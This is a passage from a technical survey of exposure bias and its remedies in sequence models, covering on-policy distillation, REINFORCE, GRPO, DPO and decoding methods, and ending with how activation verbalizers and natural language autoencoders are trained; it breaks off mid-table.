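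Professor forcing reduced the average distance between free-running and teacher-forced states from 22.8 to 16.4 in a model of chanting voices. Listeners rated its samples 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.30 for teacher forcing. For handwriting, volunteers preferred professor forcing in 77% of 768 comparisons between models trained for the same amount of time. But the teacher-forced model had trained on stretches of only 50 pen movements before it had to write 1,000, while professor forcing ran its decoder for 1,000 steps during training. A teacher-forced model trained on longer stretches would have been a better control.

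The method made no difference on word-level text or on speech sequences shorter than 100 steps, which fits the idea that exposure bias matters mostly over long sequences. On character-level text it slightly improved predictions on *reference* prefixes, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character. Exposure bias doesn't affect those predictions, so the method must also help in some other way. Schmidt suspects that most remedies for exposure bias may simply be forms of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Schmidt also complains that nobody had separated exposure bias from general performance on test data.

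### A teacher that can continue any prefix

DAgger avoids unsuitable targets by consulting an expert. Hormann and Sokolov (2021), in *Fixing exposure bias with imitation learning needs powerful oracles*, tried to build such an expert for translation. Their program searched the candidate translations of an older statistical system for the continuation that would give the best BLEU score. It scored more than 25 points above the neural model it was meant to train when given reference prefixes, but its score fell by more than 20 points when given prefixes from good but imperfect translations. Some drop was inevitable, since the program couldn't undo words already in the prefix, but the candidates also didn't cover much of what the neural model wrote. Training with this expert slightly lowered the model's BLEU score, from 34.3 to 34.1 at best.

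A large language model is a more flexible expert because it can score any prefix. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student writes a text and a stronger teacher scores every token of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, use the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{student}}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\; p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

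where *D* measures the difference between the two next-token distributions. Their method, GKD (generalized knowledge distillation), can also mix the student's texts with texts from a fixed dataset. It treats the student's text as given and adjusts only the predictions after each prefix, not the sampling that produced the prefix.

Two common choices for *D* are forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\|p_{\text{student}})$, and reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\|p_{\text{teacher}})$. Forward KL punishes a student for missing tokens that the teacher considers likely, and reverse KL punishes it for producing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. An invented example shows how they can disagree about which student is better after the prefix "The train":

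| | leaves | departs | banana | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours Student A, which gives both verbs substantial probability but often writes "banana". Reverse KL favours Student B, which gives "departs" very little probability but rarely writes nonsense. Huszár had already argued that reverse KL suits models whose samples should look realistic, but he considered it impractical because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a dataset doesn't supply. Distillation uses the teacher's probability instead.

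*MiniLLM* (2023) adopted reverse KL on the grounds that a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. It reports lower exposure bias and better long texts than standard distillation. But it changed the divergence as well as the prefixes, and reverse KL favors safe tokens, which could improve the text by itself. Reverse KL also doesn't guarantee low exposure bias. *LLMR* (2024) found high excess accumulated error in students distilled with either forward or reverse KL.

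The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 and 800 million. Every student started from a checkpoint already trained on the task by teacher forcing. For summarisation and arithmetic, standard distillation can be compared with an on-policy version that has the same forward KL objective, teacher and starting point. On average across student sizes, on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the baseline distillation methods did in summarisation, and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. In translation, where the divergence was slightly different, the figure was 1.7.

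This is the best evidence from these trials that the source of the prefixes itself matters. It isn't conclusive, because the on-policy student generated new texts throughout training while the other students reused a fixed set. New texts can reduce overfitting whichever model generates them, and generating them takes extra computation. A stricter control would have the teacher generate new texts at every step.

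*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* includes a small version of that control. Its method adds one token sampled by the student to a reference prefix, then trains the student to match the teacher's next prediction. The paper reports that adding the teacher's tokens instead was less effective. Since the student gets the same kind of guidance in both cases, this suggests that it benefits from training on its own tokens, though only one token at a time.

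### Scores and compute in 2025 and 2026

On-policy distillation has become a common way to train reasoning models. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or a similar method. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces results from the Qwen3 technical report (2025), in which a student model first learned from fixed teacher texts and then continued training in one of two ways. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

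| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher texts | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The tenfold saving provides little evidence about exposure bias, because reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own texts. In reinforcement learning, the feedback typically covers only whether the student's final answer was right, whereas a teacher scores every token. The rise from 55.0% to 74.4% doesn't isolate the effect of the prefixes either, because the student also had extra training and a new kind of feedback.

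Thinking Machines Lab ran its own version with an 8-billion-parameter student that had trained on teacher texts for 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more fixed texts would take 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write those texts. It extrapolated the 2 million from a trend and didn't train the model. The experiment is good evidence that the method takes little computation, but it is much weaker evidence about why the method works, because the teachers also differed. QwQ-32B wrote the fixed texts, while Qwen3-8B scored the student's.

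One of the lab's examples shows a limit of scoring tokens one by one. The student treated a question about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan as arithmetic. The teacher, which can solve the problem, assigned low probability to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

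### Reversed exposure bias

A teacher model may also predict less reliably when a prefix is unlike any it would write. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers, and the student was a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on each teacher's texts. They recorded the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities on reasoning written by each.

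The teacher was consistently less confident than the student in the tokens of the student's reasoning. The teacher's predictions after the student's text also diverged from its predictions after its own text, and the divergence grew with length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the teacher mostly suppresses the student's tokens and fails to show the student what to write instead.

Neither measurement shows that the teacher is wrong. If the student samples from its own distribution, the log probability it assigns to its tokens must on average be at least as high as the teacher's, because the average difference is the reverse KL, which can't be negative. Even a perfect teacher's predictions should also change when the preceding text changes. A direct test would check whether the teacher still reaches the right answer when it continues from the student's prefixes. Hormann and Sokolov's program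 failed a test of that kind, but the program was a much cruder expert than the teacher.

In the remedy, called MOTAB, a teacher monitors the student as it reasons step by step. For each step, the method computes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gives to the step's tokens. If this score falls below a threshold, the student is treated as having strayed. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may then be reasonable. The method goes back to the step where the score dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from just before it. The training text consists of the student's reasoning, including the mistake, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's correction.

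With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the resulting student averaged 66.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% after ordinary training on teacher texts. The strongest competing method, in which the teacher immediately replaces any step it rejects, reached 59.4%. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the lead over that method was only 2.5 points. When Wang and colleagues removed the backtracking, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.2% to 30.8%. This difference of 8 correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems only weakly supports the claim that teachers need clean prefixes.

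A comparison with plain on-policy distillation, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, weakens the claim further. If the teacher's guidance on flawed prefixes were mostly noise, the plain method should do badly, but the two came out about level:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher texts | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
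| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

According to Wang and colleagues, MOTAB needs much less time and memory than on-policy distillation. Once the stitched texts exist, the student learns from them by ordinary teacher forcing, on reference prefixes that contain its own mistakes.

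## Trials of scoring whole sequences, in training and during generation

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score every token. Without one, developers can use sequence-level training, which samples a complete output from the model, gives it a reward, and changes the parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The model then trains on prefixes it generated itself, like those it continues in use, and nobody has to supply the correct next token for each prefix.

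### The policy gradient

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for an output *y*, for instance its BLEU score. The aim is to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

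This is the policy gradient, and the REINFORCE algorithm estimates it from samples. The reward needn't be differentiable, because the formula only multiplies by it. Since $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, each update looks like a teacher-forced update, weighted by the reward, on text the model generated.

BLEU is never negative, so these updates never push a sampled text down directly, however bad it is. Bad texts lose probability only because good ones gain more, and that takes many samples to show. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline *b* from the reward. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show why this is safe:

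$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

As long as *b* doesn't depend on the sampled output, it doesn't change the average gradient, and a well-chosen *b* makes the individual estimates less noisy.

Suppose the model samples four translations of *Der Zug fährt um neun ab*, and the baseline is their average reward, say 0.6.

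| Sampled output | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at nine | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| The train departs at nine | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| The train goes at nine | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| The train goes to Berlin | 0.2 | −0.4 |

All four outputs begin with "The train", so the updates for those two words cancel. At the third word, the update makes "leaves" and "departs" more likely and "goes" less likely. After "The train goes", both sampled continuations have negative weights, but the weight on "to" is four times as large. If the model gives "at" a probability of 0.30 there and "to" 0.60, as in the earlier example, the update raises the network's score for "at" by 0.05 and lowers its score for "to" by 0.10, in units of the step size. The model therefore learns to continue its own flawed prefix more sensibly, which it couldn't have learned from the reference translation alone.

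The reward doesn't identify the faulty word, however. If the Berlin sentence had been the only sample, the same update would also have made "The" and "train" less likely. (Counting each output's own reward in the average shrinks the expected gradient by a quarter in a group of four, but doesn't change its direction.)

### From MIXER to GRPO

MIXER (mixed incremental cross-entropy reinforce), a method from Ranzato and colleagues, starts from a teacher-forced model. The model then samples the last two or three words of each sentence and trains on them with REINFORCE, keeping the teacher-forced loss for the earlier words. Each later round extends the sampled part two or three words further back, until the model writes the whole sentence and trains only on its own current output.

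Minimum risk training compares many outputs at once. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence and minimised the expected loss within that set, *S*:

$$\sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Δ is a loss such as negative BLEU, and α controls how strongly *Q* favours probable translations. One candidate's share can rise only if another's falls, which has much the same effect as a baseline. The original version adds the reference translation to the set, so it trains mostly on the model's own text. BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English translation, 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German.

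Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, proved that this common form of minimum risk training doesn't maximise the expected reward. Their counterexample has one parameter and uses two samples per step. The parameter settles at 0.295, but the expected reward is highest at 0.25. The expected reward is 0.560 instead of 0.563, so the example is more a theoretical objection than a practical one.

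Self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues developed for image captioning, uses the reward of the model's own greedy output as the baseline, so a sample gains probability only if its reward is higher. If greedy decoding produced the Berlin sentence, with its reward of 0.2, all three of the other translations above would gain probability. The method trains on text generated by the current model and needs no second network to estimate the baseline.

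GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations) does without sampling. Pang and He (2021), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, argue that good outputs far from the reference are hard to recognise, so exploring has little benefit. They train on reference texts with this gradient:

$$\sum_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \hat{Q}_t\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

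$\hat{Q}_t$ estimates the quality of the next few reference tokens from the probabilities that a teacher-forced model gives them. The other factor makes a token with probability 0.9 count nine times as much as one with probability 0.1. GOLD thus gives more weight to reference tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and it never trains on text the model generated.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, of which a judge preferred one. It starts from a standard problem: maximise the reward while staying close to a frozen reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution as

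$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Suppose further that the chance of a judge preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where σ is the logistic function. *Z* is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

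$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the need for a separate reward model and reports results as good as or better than those of existing reinforcement learning methods. But DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of answers that the current model didn't write, though an earlier version may have. For each pair of answers, the loss also depends only on the gap between their log ratios. If training halves the probability of both answers, the loss doesn't change, and the freed probability goes to texts that nobody compared.

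*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which returns to sampling. For each question the model writes a group of outputs, and each gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

For the four translations above, the advantages are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the group average replaces the critic, a network that other methods train to estimate the baseline and that is typically as large as the model itself. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

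In practice a slightly older copy of the model writes the outputs. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the correction for this, which weights each token by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability in the older copy. GRPO then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, a token in a good output stops contributing to the parameter update once its probability has risen by 20%. The original GRPO objective also penalises distance from a reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits that penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier. GRPO trains on text generated by the current model or a slightly earlier version of it.

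### Why the scores rise

These methods can differ from teacher forcing in where the training text comes from and in how much weight each text or token gets. The 2026 position paper by Shen and colleagues proposes giving tokens different weights in supervised fine-tuning, including negative ones, as a bridge to reinforcement learning. A comparison of ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually changes both the text and the weights. Separating them takes all four combinations:

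| Training text | Equal weights | Weights that depend on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Teacher forcing | GOLD |
| Model's own | REINFORCE with a constant reward | MIXER, self-critical training, GRPO |

No single trial covers every cell of the table, but several compare some of them. Ranzato and colleagues also tested scheduled sampling. The scores below are for greedy decoding. Summarization is scored with ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, and the other tasks are scored with BLEU.

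| Training | Summaries | Translation | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 13.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 12.2 | 20.1 | 28.2 |
| MIXER | 16.2 | 20.7 | 29.2 |

Scheduled sampling achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain in translation but worsened the results in summarisation. MIXER improved the summaries even with BLEU as the reward, reaching a ROUGE-2 score of 15.1, so about a third of its gain in summarisation depended on matching the reward to the evaluation metric. Scheduled sampling uses unsuitable targets that limit its performance, so comparing it with MIXER may understate the benefit of training on the model's own prefixes.

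The captioning results of Rennie and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the training objective. Their starting model had already been trained with its own words in up to a quarter of prefix positions, yet self-critical training raised its score on CIDEr, the measure used as the reward, from 90.9 to 106.3. That is a 17% gain, compared with 6% on METEOR, which wasn't the reward. MIXER reached 104.9 on CIDEr, so the choice of baseline mattered much less than the decision to train on the score.

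On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised BLEU from 14.2 to 16.1. Adding policy-gradient training brought a teacher-forced model to only 14.6 and GOLD to 16.4. Human raters scored the teacher-forced model's questions lower once the questions passed 14 words, but ratings of GOLD's questions stayed roughly level. Pang and He attribute the difference to exposure bias and write that GOLD trains on prefixes from the model's own distribution. This contradicts their method section, where the approximation they use reweights the next token but leaves the prefixes as they were in the data.

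So a decoder can stop deteriorating with length without training on its own text. The most likely reason is that GOLD trains it to favour safe choices, which seldom lead to unfamiliar prefixes. When each model sampled from its 20 most likely tokens, BLEU dropped to 10.1 for the teacher-forced model but only to 15.4 for the GOLD model. GOLD also raised perplexity on reference questions from 29 to 158, which means that the model assigns much less probability to many of the less common phrasings that people use.

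#### Hallucination and the source sentence

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) provides the strongest evidence for exposure bias. Its minimum risk training left the reference out of the candidate set, so all the candidates were the model's own text. This training reduced the share of hallucinated translations on unfamiliar domains from 35% to 29% for one starting model and from 33% to 26% for another, while barely changing BLEU on familiar text.

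To look for the mechanism, they also measured the probability that the model gave, for each unfamiliar source sentence, to the right translation and to a random sentence of the same length. The random sentences came from a test set of medical text, the kind of text the model was trained on. After the first few words, the teacher-forced model gave both about the same probability, so the source did little to keep it from continuing a wrong sentence. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the right translation. This is better evidence than a change in BLEU because it concerns how the model continues a wrong prefix. It still doesn't separate the two explanations, because scoring whole translations could teach a model to use the source even if the prefixes came from somewhere else.

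#### Rewards that carry no information

Choshen and colleagues tested whether the reward matters in REINFORCE training. Using BLEU as the reward raised a German–English system's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every output a reward of 1 instead raised it to 30.72.

A constant reward produces no change on average, but each update makes the sampled token more likely, and the model mostly samples tokens it already prefers. The distribution therefore tends to sharpen, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. In simulations of a single prediction, REINFORCE made the right token the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that such training helps mainly where the model is already nearly right.

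Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test on talks, with one model that had trained on the same talks and another that had trained on different material. These are their BLEU scores with a beam of five:

| Training | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
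| BLEU as reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| BLEU minus average reward | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Teacher forcing on references | – | 29.4 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any informative reward did but brought no improvement, so sharpening can't explain the gains from the informative rewards. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because both found that reinforcement learning added little on familiar material. Kiegeland and Kreutzer argue that a model has little to learn from feedback on data it has already trained on.

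The constant reward also covers the case of training on a model's own text with equal weights, which had almost no effect. This is unsurprising, since a model trained to copy itself gets no information about which of its continuations were mistakes. The benefit of training on a model's own prefixes depends on having some way to evaluate what follows them, whether a reward or a teacher's probabilities. Where references for the new domain were available, plain teacher forcing on them outperformed every reward.

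#### Large models

Choshen and colleagues' warning about rare tokens applies less to large models, which often answer correctly on at least some attempts. If the chance of a right answer is 5% per attempt, a group of 64 samples contains at least one 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 6%, and most groups provide no signal because they contain no right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods.

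Recent comparisons with supervised fine-tuning don't establish the cause. The Qwen3 comparison in the previous section had no control that used as much computation for training on more teacher texts as was used for reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues argue in a position paper that more data and larger models won't remove the problem, because weighting all tokens equally lets easy ones dominate training. They base this on their interpretation of other groups' results rather than a controlled trial. The matched comparison in on-policy distillation remains better evidence that the source of the prefixes matters in itself.

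### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Training on sampled outputs removes the mismatch between prefixes in training and generation, but a reward that scores the wrong thing introduces other errors. For example, a reward might count the word pairs that an output shares with the reference translation "The train leaves at nine". The mistranslation "The train leaves at five" shares three of the four pairs, while the correct translation "The train departs at nine" shares only two. A model trained on this reward will learn to favor the mistranslation.

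Training on one real metric can also worsen the score on another. When Ranzato and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE-2, its BLEU score was 5.8, lower than the 8.2 from teacher forcing and the 9.3 from training on BLEU. Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained a translation model with a loss based on TER, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference. Its score on NIST, a relative of BLEU, fell from 8.26 to 6.02. Even its TER was slightly worse than after training on BLEU, possibly because the loss scored single sentences while the evaluation scored the whole test set.

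*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to probe automatic metrics and reported that BLEURT, a learned metric, rates some output highly whatever the reference is. DPO has no explicit reward to exploit, but *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open whether a slight decline late in training was the same kind of over-optimisation. Applying DPO or GRPO to activation verbalizers also requires choosing a score, which may not penalise fluent but false details.

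### Measures taken during generation

Developers can also change how a model generates text without retraining it. Beam search needs no outside check, because it ranks partial texts by the model's own probabilities. It raised the CIDEr score of Rennie and colleagues' starting captioner from 90.9 to 94.0, a much smaller gain than training on that score produced. On unfamiliar domains, Wang and Sennrich found that hallucinations rose from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50. With a model that had undergone minimum risk training, the same change raised them from 24% to 32%. A wide beam retains a hallucination despite its improbable first few words, and later words barely lower its score.

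*Beyond Maximum-Likelihood Training*, a thesis by Arora (2024), describes a decoder that is usually greedy and samples only when the model's uncertainty rises above the range usual for human text. The method needs human text to set that range but needs no check on the output, and its reported benefits are in fluency and fit with the context, not truth. The thesis also covers DIRECTOR, which adds a classifier to the decoder and combines its output with the next-token probabilities at every step. The classifier learns from labelled examples of toxic, repetitive or contradictory text.

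Sampling several answers and taking a vote also works without an outside check, provided that the answers are short enough to count and the right one is the most common. When 40% of samples are right, a large vote almost always succeeds if no wrong answer exceeds 20%, but almost always fails if 45% of samples agree on the same wrong answer. In the second case, adding samples makes failure more certain. Voting therefore can't remove errors that samples share because of a weakness in the model.

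Reranking can find a rare correct answer, but only with a check that distinguishes it from wrong ones. With 64 samples, a perfect check would raise the 5% success rate above to 96%. If the check instead accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, picking at random from the accepted answers succeeds only about a third of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

Commercial systems use reranking at scale. *PSG* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender on the video platform Kuaishou in which a generator proposes several lists and a separate evaluator picks one. The generator writes two items per step, which halves the number of steps. Because the worst-case bound on compounding error grows with the square of the number of steps, this cuts the bound to about a quarter. In live use, decoding was 1.83 times as fast and time spent per user rose by 0.178%. The evaluator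 also supplies the reward for GRPO training, so its mistakes affect both what the generator learns and which list is chosen, but the behaviour of live users provides an independent check.

Checking and revising works best when the check adds information that isn't in the model's prefix, such as the reminders of the true count in Serval's ledger experiment. Asking a model to revise its own failed work is less reliable, and the small model in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* did better when it started over.

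A model can sometimes check its own work if it doesn't see its earlier answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its own false claims in new conversations, it identified most of them as false. This works only for errors caused by the earlier context, not for errors in what the model has learned. Even with a reliable verifier, a model can still make new errors after a correct prefix, as in Majumdar's analysis.

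## How a decoder is taught to describe another model's activations

Every remedy so far compares the decoder's output with a reference text, a teacher's probabilities or a score for the finished sequence. Nobody has a correct description of an activation for such a comparison, so developers of activation verbalizers have to train on a substitute, such as facts about the text that the activation came from. The choice of substitute determines whether the verbalizer learns from reference prefixes, its own prefixes, or neither.

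### Vectors in place of words

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and its layers then update the vector at every position. A verbalizer takes in an activation through one of these vectors. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and a program either replaces that token's vector with the activation or adds the activation to it. The verbalizer then generates text from the prompt as it would from any other.

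*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, that use an ordinary language model to describe activations without further training. The model was teacher-forced only during its original training on text, in which no placeholder ever held a vector from a deep layer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could answer questions about short texts from only the activation at the last token. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes answered 99% of the questions, but its answers scored 0.03 out of 1, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA, a trained method. So a model may answer fluently even when it can't read the vector.

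### Training on questions and answers

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a decoder on a generated dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. The answers come from what the developers know about the source of the activations. For example, if the developers instruct an assistant to talk like a pirate, they can take activations from the conversation and ask about the assistant's tone, already knowing the answer.

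Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two more tasks. One consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the other, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. The whole dataset had about a million examples. The activation enters after the second layer, where it joins the vector already at the placeholder:

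$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $v_i$ is the activation and $h_i$ is the placeholder's vector. The formula rescales the activation to the length of $h_i$, so that activations from different layers have the same magnitude. Karvonen and colleagues add the two vectors because replacing the placeholder's vector with the activation made activations grow excessively during training.

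Zhao and colleagues describe the training of such question-answering verbalizers as teacher-forced and criticize it for giving little feedback on the quality of the verbalizers' output. Teacher forcing matters little when the oracle answers yes or no, because a one-word answer has no earlier output that could contain a mistake, but it matters more when the oracle writes 20 tokens of a passage.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* lets one decoder read the activations of several models. A small extra network, called an adapter, converts each activation into a row of soft tokens, which are vectors that fill positions in the prompt but don't match any word. In the first stage of training, the adapter learns to make a frozen decoder reproduce up to 64 tokens of the source text from one activation. In the second, the adapter and some weights added to the decoder learn to answer questions. According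 to the appendix, both stages use the ordinary teacher-forced loss, averaged over tokens, with the soft tokens and any question as the input.

Zhao and colleagues start with a similar loss for reproducing the source text. They point out that it weights all reference tokens equally, so a name or date counts no more than a comma. They therefore follow it with preference training on the verbalizer's own attempts.

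### Natural language autoencoders

Question-answering methods need sources that the developers already know something about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by scoring a description on whether a second model can recover the activation from it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into a restricted code and then reproduce the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text.

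Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt for four or five short snippets about a vector. The activation *h*, multiplied by a large fixed constant, replaces the embedding of a special token in the prompt, and the verbalizer samples a description *z* at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers with little disturbance and reaches later layers whose weights can interpret it.

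The activation reconstructor (AR) keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It reads *z* without seeing the activation, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last vector into a reconstruction. The two halves share one loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

AV is the verbalizer, and every *h* has length 1. Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus this loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average.

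#### The warm start

The loss does not require readable text, and some early runs that started from plain copies of the model degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut text snippets at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

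The verbalizer's half of this warm start uses teacher forcing, with Claude's text as the reference prefix. The full warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) give the number of snippets as about 500,000 and note that Claude's guesses about the model's thinking are in practice descriptions of the text.

One snippet describes a purge of Korean officials and breaks off mid-word, at "Annals of the Jos". In its list, Claude notes that the word must become "Joseon", the name of the dynasty. Claude also gives the date of the arrests, 15 November 1519, and quotes two section headings. Claude could read all of this in the text, but the verbalizer has to learn to write it from a single vector, the one at "Jos".

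#### The two updates

After the warm start, the verbalizer trains on descriptions that it writes itself. At each step it samples several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns every description back into a vector. The reconstructor, with parameters θ, then takes an ordinary regression step that moves its outputs closer to the true activations:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{h,z}\big[\nabla_\theta \|h - \text{AR}_\theta(z)\|^2\big]$$

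Since gradients can't pass through sampled words, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative error as its reward:

$$r(h,z) = -\|h - \text{AR}_\theta(z)\|^2$$

For the open models, training uses GRPO, which compares each sample with the average of its group. If the original vector and its reconstruction both have length 1, the reward equals −(2 − 2 cos α), where α is the angle between them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this reward ranges from 0 for a perfect match through −2 for a right angle to −4 for the opposite direction. A penalty on the KL divergence from the warm-started verbalizer keeps the text close to Claude's style. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

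Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. Its warm start uses question answering and the prediction of nearby tokens instead of summaries, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) keeps the two-phase recipe, with 500 steps of GRPO and groups of eight descriptions. In one version, the verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at once, but the reconstructor has to recover only one of them.

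| Method | What the verbalizer learns to write | Prefix in training |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, SelfIE | No training on activations | – |
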